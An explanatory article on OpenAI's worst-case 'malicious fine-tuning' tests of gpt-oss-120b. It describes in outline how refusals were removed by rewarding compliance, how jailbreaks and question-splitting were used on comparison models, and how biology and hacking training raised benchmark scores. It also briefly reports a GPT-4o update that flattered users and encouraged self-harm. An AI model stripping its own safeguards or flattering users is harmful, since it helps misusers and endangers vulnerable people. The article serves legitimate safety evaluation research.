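# Worst-case fine-tuning tests in risk claims for open-weight AI models

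## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and release risk claims

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually publish safety results for the version they release, but other people can train the model further, and their versions may behave quite differently. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer tries to account for this before release by training a private copy to be as dangerous as possible and evaluating that copy as well. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss, a pair of text-only language models it released in August 2025, and called the procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

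### What leaves the developer's hands

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets their values, which hold everything the model has learned. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights, takes up about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Training it took 2.1 million processor-hours, and anyone can download the resulting weights for free.

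Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens (words or parts of words) y₁ … yₙ, training lowers −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is small when the model already gives that answer a high probability. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader gives each one a score r(x, y), and training adjusts the weights to raise the average score. This suits tasks where answers are easier to check than to produce, such as writing computer code that either passes its tests or fails them.

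Developers use both methods for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but the same methods can also remove refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on the gpt-oss tests, by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe prompts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that looked safe as released. In their view, enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them laborious.

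A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers, so it can also filter what users send and receive, watch for misuse, close accounts or replace the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast that episode with gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have taken back. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines.

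After publishing a model's weights, a developer can no longer enforce filters or withdraw old versions. Users can leave out a filter that ships with the model, and old copies keep working after the developer publishes a corrected version. The developer also generally cannot see who runs these copies or what they use them for.

### Willingness, ability and three levels of test

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Suppose a company trains a cooking model to refuse every question about soufflés, then releases it. A tester asks the released model a hundred soufflé questions, and it scores zero because it refuses them all. This is an as-released test, which measures what users get if they don't modify the model.

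The tester then trains a copy of the model, rewarding it for answering until it stops refusing. This refusal-removed version, which developers often call "helpful-only", attempts all hundred questions and gets forty right. Its knowledge of soufflés came from the original training, not the extra training, and the refusals had hidden it.

Next the tester trains the copy on pastry chefs' notes, on recipes with planted mistakes for it to find, and on searching the web for help. This capability-trained version gets sixty-five right. Some of the gain comes from new skill and some from the web search, and a careful tester would try to report the two separately. The general word for this effort, whether it goes into training, tools or better prompts, is elicitation. When elicitation is weak, a low score may reflect the tester's limited effort more than the model's ability.

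In their gpt-oss paper, Wallace and colleagues gave the released model a score of 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. It scored zero because it would not answer, so the result does not measure its ability. As-released tests can still measure ability when the model answers the questions. Most of the biology benchmarks in the paper ask about things like faulty laboratory procedures, which are not openly malicious, and the safety-trained model mostly answers them. Its scores on those benchmarks do reflect what it knows, but they don't show what further training would add.

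Developers can also build safety measures other than refusal training into the weights. For example, OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data. This kind of filtering is meant to limit what the model can do, and an attacker cannot reverse it merely by rewarding compliance but has to supply the missing knowledge. This is one reason to keep refusal-removed and capability-trained results separate.

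### Absolute risk and the High threshold

None of the three scores establishes whether a person in a kitchen could get a soufflé to rise with the model's help. That is a question of uplift. Novice uplift is help that lets an untrained person do harm they could not otherwise do. Developers seldom measure uplift directly, and instead judge from test scores whether the model has crossed a risk threshold.

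OpenAI's threshold comes from its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to decide what protections a model needs. The version that applied to gpt-oss, dated 15 April 2025, defines High capability as one that would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", where severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known threats, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

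The framework defines a "novice" as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the policy, gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example of basic training. Because such a person already knows more than a complete beginner, the model has less of a gap to fill. The threshold is therefore easier to reach than the everyday word suggests, and a finding that a model falls short of High is a little stronger. Wallace and colleagues shorten the definition and leave out both the explanation of "novice" and the 2021 baseline, so their readers could easily picture a complete beginner. Even the full definition gives no figure for how many novices would have to succeed, or for how much help counts as meaningful.

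A model that reaches High must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it. For malicious users, the framework gives three examples of what such safeguards could achieve: refusals that withstand attempts to bypass them, monitoring that catches misuse in time, and access only for people OpenAI has reason to trust. Releasing the weights defeats all three. A developer under this policy can therefore justify publishing weights mainly by showing that the model is below High even after an attacker has modified it. OpenAI's 2024 comment mentioned another option for a future model that turned out to be dangerous, which is to strengthen society's defenses before release, for instance by better screening orders for synthetic DNA, but that is mostly outside one company's control.

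The definitions may change, because OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its closed models have also passed the threshold that mattered for gpt-oss. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High in cybersecurity, and in September 2026 its *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical, the level above High, for the first time.

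### Marginal risk

A comparison with a threshold of this kind is a claim about absolute risk, which is how dangerous the model is regardless of what else exists. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If a rival's free cooking model already answers sixty-four soufflé questions correctly, a new one that answers sixty-five adds almost nothing. To estimate marginal risk, the tester needs comparators, which are other models evaluated on the same tests.

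The biology threshold also compares a model with other tools, but its baseline is fixed at what was available in 2021. The baseline for marginal risk rises whenever someone releases a capable open-weight model. The two measures can therefore give different results. A model below the High threshold may still be the most helpful one available for download, while one above it may add little risk if an equally capable model is already in circulation.

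For gpt-oss, OpenAI used marginal risk as an additional hurdle. Even if an attacker could not bring the model to High, OpenAI asked whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave this question more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little after releasing the weights. Marginal reasoning can also loosen a standard. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

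### Practice before August 2025

The idea of testing a deliberately altered model predates gpt-oss. In the first version of its framework, dated 18 December 2023, OpenAI committed to running its evaluations on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no mitigations in place, and called this the "worst known case". The commitment covered its models in general, most of which it had no plans to publish.

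A few months later, OpenAI applied the idea to open weights in the comment already mentioned. It submitted the comment on 27 March 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that had asked for opinions on models with widely available weights. OpenAI wrote that a rigorous assessment should test a "reasonable range" of the changes that bad actors could "feasibly" make to the model, including fine-tuning. The gpt-oss model card quotes this passage, introducing it only as the company's longstanding view. The passage asks for less than a "worst case" test. This difference mattered little in 2024. OpenAI said in the same comment that it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky, so the loss of safeguards had limited consequences for the time being.

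Wallace and colleagues describe the 2024 papers on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as estimating possible harm by reporting how readily the models refused unsafe prompts. The key flaw they see in this method is that it studies only the released version of a model. This weakness was already known by then, and they cite research from 2023 and 2024 in which supervised fine-tuning removed the safeguards of open models.

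Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, evaluations should approximate what the expected attacker could get out of the model, with refusals close to zero, the best available supporting software, and fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Because elicitation techniques keep improving, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Four months later, Wallace and colleagues wrote that they wanted to understand the "ceiling" for misuse. Both descriptions can be true of the same result if the ceiling is what the best-equipped testers could reach that summer and the lower bound concerns what others might manage later. But a lower bound gives less assurance than a ceiling about a model that cannot be withdrawn once released.

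### What a complete claim has to state

An outsider can check the claim that a model is safe to release only if the developer says which version it tested, against which attacker, with which tools, and compared with what.

Which version is tested matters even when the underlying weights hardly differ. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, tested a closed model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It compared several variants of one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) with different safeguards switched on. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request for help evading screening, while an early variant without the external filters rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Reporting only that "GPT-6.2 Astra" refused would hide this difference, and for open-weight models the relevant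 behaviour is the unfiltered one.

The assumed attacker is defined by the skill, money, data and equipment that a risk claim expects a misuser to have. A result that assumes someone with a rented processor and a weekend does not carry over to a well-funded laboratory. Tools also matter, because a model that can search the web may answer questions that it would fail from memory. If the tester trains the new model hard but runs the comparison models as released, the comparison models will look weaker than an attacker could make them, and the new model's marginal risk will look larger than it is.

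For gpt-oss and biology, a claim in this form would be roughly as follows. To simulate a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, OpenAI trained a near-final checkpoint of the 120b model to comply with harmful requests and to do better at biology with a web browser. Its internal Safety Advisory Group judged that the trained model was still below High capability. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model scored nearly the same without such training.

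## How OpenAI built worst-case versions of gpt-oss

OpenAI first tried malicious fine-tuning on a different model, o4-mini, whose weights it keeps private. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was one of the outside reviewers of the method and saw those early results in a draft (METR, 2025). OpenAI then made some of the changes the reviewers asked for and ran the procedure on gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues published the results on 5 August 2025, the same day as the model card.

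OpenAI made one version of gpt-oss with refusals removed and two versions trained for greater capability, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. It kept all three private. OpenAI describes the training only in outline because a fuller account could help attackers, so outsiders can follow the design but cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The conference abstract describes the same method, kinds of comparison and findings, but ends differently. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version, they write instead that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The later statement is a claim about marginal risk, which readers can dispute on the evidence without knowing how OpenAI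 reached its decision.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who understands machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and can collect data on the harmful subject. The attacker can also spend heavily on computing, for example a seven-figure sum in US dollars on processor time. That is enough for a lot of further training on a finished model, but they assume the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch. OpenAI's model card describes the same attacker but gives no dollar figure.

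The attacker defined in the paper is a well-funded technical team, although OpenAI and its reviewers also used the phrase "low-resource actors". METR had asked OpenAI to state how much computing, skill and data it assumed such actors would have, and treats the paper's definition as the answer. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss on a large scale and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. This case falls outside what OpenAI asked METR to consider because it involves more resources than the assumed attacker has, not because the start-up means well. Wallace and colleagues accept that dangerous skills can be a by-product of harmless training in science or security.

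OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about novices, who could not carry out this training themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, and they think this helps them estimate an upper bound on novice uplift. That reasoning works for a novice who has to do everything alone, but it is weaker for one who downloads a version that somebody else has trained. Wallace and colleagues also point to "uncensored" versions of other open models that anyone can download.

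OpenAI simulated an attacker using its most effective internal techniques and the same training software it used for its own reasoning models. It probably had better methods than such an attacker would, and it certainly had some data that outsiders do not.

### What a seven-figure budget buys

OpenAI says the original training run of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which allows a rough check on the assumption that the attacker could not start from scratch. If renting one H100 costs $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, about 24% of the run, and $5 million buys 2.5 million hours, more than the whole run.

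The actual price depends on the date and the type of contract. Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025) quotes an index price of $2.36 for June 2025, two months before the release. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, cites a low of $1.70 for one-year contracts in October 2025. Prices had risen by mid-October 2026, when an index of transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

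| Price per H100-hour | Share of the run that $1 million buys | Share that $5 million buys | Cost of all 2.1 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70, one-year contracts, October 2025 (Akash Network) | 28% | 140% | $3.6 million |
| $2.36, rental index, June 2025 (Crosley) | 20% | 101% | $5.0 million |
| $2.74, transactions, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 17% | 87% | $5.8 million |
| $3.53, advertised median, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 13% | 67% | $7.4 million |

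Even at the highest of these prices, the processor time for the whole run would cost a seven-figure sum. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, needed just over a tenth of the hours, so its run would cost less than $1 million at any price in the table.

A real project would cost more than this, perhaps several times more. The 2.1 million H100-hours cover one successful run, without the failed attempts or the smaller experiments that settle a model's design. OpenAI gives the figure in its description of pretraining, so it may not include the later reinforcement learning. A developer would also have to collect and clean trillions of tokens of text and pay for skilled staff. Getting the processors to work together is another difficulty. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 88 days to complete 2.1 million hours.

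Still, the calculation suggests that a lack of expertise and data, more than a lack of compute, keeps the assumed attacker from training a comparable model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues name both expertise and compute as obstacles, but an attacker with a budget near the top of the seven-figure range could pay for the compute. The assumption that the attacker can't train such a model is reasonable in another respect, because anyone who could build a model like gpt-oss would gain little from downloading it.

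The seven-figure budget is an assumption about what an attacker could spend, not the amount OpenAI spent. Wallace and colleagues do not give the cost of their own runs, and OpenAI lists cost estimates in the model card's appendix as something to follow up later. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the experiment used most of the assumed budget or a small part of it.

### Removing refusals

All the altered versions started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, not the weights OpenAI released. Wallace and colleagues say the two have similar capabilities. The model card reports results for the released weights, so its numbers differ slightly from the paper's.

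That checkpoint had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, so the researchers did not expect further training to make the model much better in general, but they thought it might improve particular dangerous skills. They trained and tested the model at its highest reasoning effort, the setting at which it works longest before answering.

To remove refusals, OpenAI added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. This method does not require example answers, unlike the supervised fine-tuning that earlier researchers had mostly used.

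If the grader in this kind of training rewards only compliance, the model may learn to agree to everything while its answers get worse. Wallace and colleagues checked for this with general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They report that after they mildly adjusted the training settings, refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its general ability. OpenAI had already used this procedure to make refusal-removed versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent.

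The authors included this version in all their experiments alongside the capability-trained ones. This matters most for biology, where the two kinds of training overlapped.

### Biology training

The biology training data included the refusal-removal prompts, so the same run made the model both more willing to answer and more skilled at biology. Comparing this model with the version that only had its refusals removed shows roughly how much of the improvement came from each change.

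A large part of the training was practice with a web browser. gpt-oss could already browse, but OpenAI wanted it to browse better because earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. OpenAI trained the model end to end, meaning that each attempt included everything the model did to reach an answer, including its reasoning, its searches and what it read. OpenAI also reused the browsing exercises it had made for Deep Research, its product for long web investigations.

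The biology data came partly from public question sets on biology, chemistry, DNA cloning and laboratory protocols. OpenAI added its own data, including multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry and a set on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down. It had built the tacit knowledge set with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

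In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI made extra training data for that skill. It had o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. METR had also urged OpenAI to add data of this kind. The method is an efficient way to produce exercises because the answers are known in advance. But a language model may not insert the kinds of errors that spoil experiments in practice, so a model trained this way could become good at finding inserted errors without improving much at finding real ones.

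Some of this training material was close to the tests that followed. One of the tests also asks about errors in published protocols, and OpenAI built another with Gryphon Scientific. Training on similar questions can raise a model's scores without giving it the wider skill. This would be a weakness in most evaluations, but it is easier to defend in a worst-case test because it should make the model look more dangerous. However, the training may have given less attention to skills outside the tests, which an attacker might want.

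### Cybersecurity training

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges. These are contest puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or decodes an encrypted message to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. They suit reinforcement learning because a computer can immediately check whether the flag is right.

OpenAI took cybersecurity challenges from public competitions and sorted most of them into high-school, college and professional levels. It trained the model on 264 challenges from the two easier levels and a group with no assigned level, and saved the professional ones for the final test. To decide when to stop training, it used Cybench, another public collection, after removing a few challenges that overlapped with its own. A model that keeps improving on its training challenges but not on new ones is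 probably memorising, and more training of the same kind will not help.

The model typed commands in a terminal inside an isolated container with common security-testing tools already installed. It would reason about the challenge, run a command, read the output and decide what to try next. It could also use a web browser. Removing refusals could add little here because the unmodified model never refused these tasks.

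Many of the challenges covered cryptography, and others covered web applications, forensics and several ways of reverse-engineering or exploiting programs. None involved real-world zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about. The model therefore got no direct training in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice, which is part of OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity.

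The final test also included five small emulated networks that the model had not trained on. In these, it had to carry out a longer attack from beginning to end. Wallace and colleagues describe the networks as harder than the puzzles but simpler than a real company's systems.

The authors tried several other ways to get more out of the model:

- They had an internal precursor of o3 solve training challenges, kept the successful attempts and fine-tuned gpt-oss to imitate them. In one variant, gpt-oss first reworded each attempt, so that the text would be closer to what it would write itself.
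- They had the model suggest several possible commands at each step and pick the best one.
- They estimated how many times the model would have to retry professional challenges to solve most of them, since a real attacker can often keep trying.
- On biology questions, they had the model answer the same multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer.

Imitation and choosing between commands gained at most four percentage points, and the biology vote did not help. These results give some reassurance that OpenAI did not miss an easy improvement, although the additions were all fairly simple. Other researchers have had better results with systems in which one agent tracks the overall plan and assigns parts of the work to other agents. Wallace and colleagues mention this research and acknowledge that their tools were more basic.

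### Keeping answers off the web

Web access makes it harder to train and test a model fairly, because people often publish solutions to capture-the-flag challenges and many laboratory protocols are online. A model that finds the solution on a website gets a good score without having the skill. Training makes this worse because reinforcement learning rewards whatever led to the right answer, so the model would learn to look for solutions instead of working them out.

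For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used o3 to search for every site that had a solution or the source code for one of the challenges. They repeated the search a few times to make the list more complete, then blocked the sites. They also blocked any page that contained the correct flag or the name of the challenge, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. They saw no cases of the model using its browser to cheat.

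The biology tests also had blocklists, which included protocols.io, a repository of laboratory methods. On two of these tests, OpenAI also used a classifier to look for cheating in the model's browsing records, and staff checked every record it flagged. For a new test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI avoided the cheating problem by asking PhD biologists to write down procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online.

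A blocklist cannot remove solutions that a model has already memorised. The capture-the-flag challenges were public, and gpt-oss may have seen solutions to some of them in its original training, which included text up to June 2024. That would make the model look more capable than it is, but in a worst-case estimate, overstating capability is less worrying than understating it.

Blocking websites may also make the biology scores understate what the model could do with the whole web available, at least on problems that resemble published ones. A real attacker could use the blocked sites, and a site full of laboratory methods is useful even to someone who is not looking for test answers.

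### What the experiment left out

OpenAI did not make worst-case versions of gpt-oss-20b. The 120b model is the natural choice for estimating the most an attacker could achieve because it is more capable. But the smaller model runs on computers with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory and should be cheaper to retrain, so more people can alter it.

Wallace and colleagues also left out AI self-improvement, which is the third category in OpenAI's framework, after cybersecurity and the combined category of biology and chemistry. A model is rated High in this category if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss was nowhere near that level and thought fine-tuning would add little, because the model had already been trained on many software and research tasks. They report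 that OpenAI tested the released and refusal-removed versions in this category but did not make a capability-trained one.

The category's name includes chemistry, and the training data contained some, but all the tests the authors list for the category are about biology. The results therefore provide very little information about chemical weapons.

A more important omission, given the attacker's budget, is renewed pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a very large body of text. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining text and cut several biology datasets in it by about half. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get further by pretraining the model on the filtered-out documents than by using reinforcement learning alone. At the June 2025 price, $1 million would buy about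 a fifth of the processor-hours used in the original run, so the assumed attacker could afford to try, though finding the right documents might be harder.

OpenAI has some indirect evidence that restoring the missing biology data would not quickly make gpt-oss much better at biology. It had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, which has about the same general capability as gpt-oss. After the same refusal-removal training, the two models did about equally well in biology. If the missing half had mattered much, o4-mini should have been ahead. The comparison is less informative about the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out, because it was designed to test the effect of halving the datasets.

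OpenAI did not apply malicious fine-tuning to the other open-weight models in the comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues say they did not have the capacity to do this for every model. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, to make these models answer, but did not give them a browser. As a partial substitute, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that appears to use a DeepSeek model with web access. They used o3 as the closed model for comparison. In biology, they used a version of o3 with refusals removed, to represent what an attacker might get out of a closed model with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful question into harmless parts.

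OpenAI's researchers accept that this unequal treatment underestimates what an attacker could do with the other open models. It probably makes the marginal risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was, but it doesn't affect the comparison with the High threshold.

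## What the gpt-oss tests found in biology and cybersecurity

Malicious fine-tuning greatly raised gpt-oss-120b's scores on questions about making biological threats, mostly because the model stopped refusing to answer. It improved the model's ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures much less, and that ability stayed below expert level. It had little effect on hacking ability. On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned versions generally scored below o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to be below High capability.

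### The biology tests

Most of the biology tests are proxies: harmless questions about skills that a person making a biological weapon would also need. The clearest exception is a set of long-form questions that OpenAI designed with Gryphon Scientific. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An older OpenAI model, o1-preview, grades the answers against a detailed rubric. According to OpenAI's model card, a biosecurity expert checked the grading, and the company revised the rubric and the grader in response. Human experts score about 20% on these questions.

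Another set, also made with Gryphon Scientific, uses multiple-choice questions to test tacit knowledge and troubleshooting across the same five stages. To answer some of them, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Others are easy only for someone who has tried the procedure. OpenAI reports that the 80th-percentile expert scored 63% and that the consensus baseline, which uses the experts' most common answer to each question, was 80%.

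ProtocolQA has 108 questions about common published laboratory protocols. Each question introduces a serious error into a protocol, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI changed the questions from multiple-choice to short-answer to make the test harder and more realistic. Nineteen PhD scientists took it, and their median score was 42%.

For ProtocolQA, OpenAI also gives a higher expert score of 54%, which the model card calls the consensus baseline and the paper by Wallace and colleagues calls the 80th percentile. The paper is more likely to be right, because it defines a consensus as the most common multiple-choice answer and this version of ProtocolQA has no answer choices. Either way, every model scored below the median expert.

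TroubleshootingBench, the new test built from unpublished protocols, covers small practical errors, such as homogenising a tissue sample incorrectly. Scientists submitted more than 100 protocols and wrote three questions for each, and OpenAI kept 52 protocols after a quality check. Twelve other PhD experts and the models then answered the same 52 questions, one per protocol. The 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%, which OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. With only 12 experts, that number depends largely on two or three people's scores.

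The fifth test uses questions from SecureBio about troubleshooting virology experiments. The model card reports results on 350 of them. All the models beat the average human score of 40%, and o3 did best. Wallace and colleagues used an updated version of the test, on which human experts average 22%. Many of its questions include laboratory images, which gpt-oss cannot process, so they ran only the 101 that can be answered from text. The 22% is for the full set, so it isn't a proper baseline for those 101 questions.

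### Scores before and after training

The table shows the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues plot for the other four tests. Each gpt-oss row adds something to the row above it.

| Model | Long-form threat questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, unaltered | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| + refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
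| + browser | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| + biology training data | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, no browser | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2, no browser | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, no browser | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, browser | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) | 42 (median), 54 (higher baseline) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

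On the long-form questions, removing refusals produced 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained, or 87%. The model already had most of the knowledge but had refused to provide it. The browser and the biology data each added between four and five points.

The unaltered model already answered most of the questions in the other three sets, so removing refusals could do little to raise its scores. After removal, the score barely changed on two of the sets and fell by four points on ProtocolQA. That is about four questions out of 108, so the drop may be due to chance.

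The browser helped most with tacit knowledge, where it added 8.4 points, probably because some answers on that test require finding the right paper or person. It added 3.1 points on ProtocolQA and less than one on TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not on the web. These gains may come partly from practice in using the browser as well as from access to the web.

The last step, adding biology data, comes closest to measuring new skill. It raised the four scores by 4.6, 0.3, 2.6 and 1.1 points, an average of about two. OpenAI had written extra training material to improve error-finding, yet the model got only about three more questions right on ProtocolQA and less than one more on TroubleshootingBench.

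Such a small gain could mean that gpt-oss was already close to the limit of what further training could teach it about laboratory work, in which case other attackers would also struggle. It could also mean that the training data was too limited or artificial, and that an attacker with better data could do more. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Wallace and colleagues describe their data as fairly small in scale and incomplete in the skills it covers.

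OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, yet o4-mini did about as well as gpt-oss in biology. This also suggests that the halving did little to make gpt-oss safer. Any protection would have to come from the separate filter for hazardous documents.

### How close the model came to expert level

The altered gpt-oss scored more than three times the expert baseline on the long-form questions, and so did all the other models once they answered. OpenAI did not consider any of the models in the table High in biology, so passing this test is not enough to reach that threshold. The scores show that the models can assemble written information about each stage of an attack, but are much weaker evidence about whether a reader could do the laboratory work.

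On tacit knowledge, the model beat the 80th-percentile expert by almost 13 points but fell four points short of the consensus. It was clearly below expert level only on the protocol tests. On ProtocolQA, it would have needed about 15 more correct answers to match the median expert and about 28 to match the higher baseline. On TroubleshootingBench, it was about six correct answers short of the threshold.

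OpenAI's model card reasons that gpt-oss would be of limited help because it is weak at debugging complex protocols and cannot interpret images, as laboratory work often requires. The second reason depends on the attacker using gpt-oss alone. Someone could photograph a failed experiment and have another model describe the picture, although the description might leave out details.

METR point out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four earlier biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of ProtocolQA inflated models' scores, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. gpt-oss scored far below the experts on the corrected test, but much of the case for placing it below High now depends on 108 questions about published protocols and 52 about unpublished ones.

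OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss should be below High because the company had placed o3 below High, and the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most of the company's tests. The largest gaps were on the protocol tests, where o3 led by 11.0 and 6.5 points.

The two models scored nearly the same on tacit knowledge. The paper's text puts gpt-oss one point ahead, but the scores in its table put o3 about one point ahead, which matches the model card's ranking. A difference this small does not affect the overall conclusion.

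The comparison is more reassuring the further o3 was below the High threshold. METR describe o3 as close to that threshold in biology, and OpenAI had been treating its ChatGPT agent model as High in that domain since July 2025. So o3 is a demanding benchmark for an open-weight model to stay under, but a model only slightly below it does not have a large margin of safety.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio and OpenAI also ran four automated tests that SecureBio supplied, including the text-only virology test. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers knowledge needed to work with pathogens that experts selected. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on common laboratory methods, and World-Class Biology has 70 open-ended questions about expertise that very few people have.

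Over all four tests, Wallace and colleagues report that the worst-case versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3. They scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, which Perplexity Deep Research represented. The scores on the three tests other than virology follow the same pattern:

| Model | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-class biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
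| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 | 46.2 |
| + browser | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| + biology training data | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, no browser | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 | 46.0 |
| o3, refusals removed, browser | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 | 50.4 |

The browser added 4.6 points to gpt-oss's average on the outside tests, while the biology data lowered it slightly. The same data had raised every score on OpenAI's own tests. Some of the training material resembled those tests, so part of that improvement may have come from familiarity with the type of question. The differences are small enough that chance could also explain them, but the outside tests show no sign that the extra biology training made the model more knowledgeable in general.

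These results also weaken the argument based on o3. Its lead over the altered gpt-oss came entirely from World-Class Biology. The altered gpt-oss scored higher on the pathogen and molecular biology tests, and a developer who had only those tests would have concluded that the two models were about equally capable.

The model card describes SecureBio's findings somewhat differently. It reports that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but remained below OpenAI's o3 models in "overall reliability and depth". That judgement draws on a wider assessment that also included longer biological design tasks, agent-based challenges and manual probing. The two accounts are compatible if gpt-oss roughly matches o3 in knowledge but is less dependable on long tasks.

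### Comparison with other open models

The fully altered gpt-oss averaged 50.3 across OpenAI's four tests, compared with 46.3 for DeepSeek R1-0528, 45.9 for Qwen3 Thinking and 43.7 for Kimi K2. But an attacker could use a different model for each task. Taking the best existing open model for each test gives an average of 48.4, less than two points below gpt-oss.

Results on individual tests varied widely around the average. Qwen3 and DeepSeek beat the altered gpt-oss on long-form threat questions, and Kimi K2 was only a point behind it on tacit knowledge. gpt-oss led by 4.4 points on ProtocolQA and by 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues found the TroubleshootingBench lead statistically significant, even for the unaltered model.

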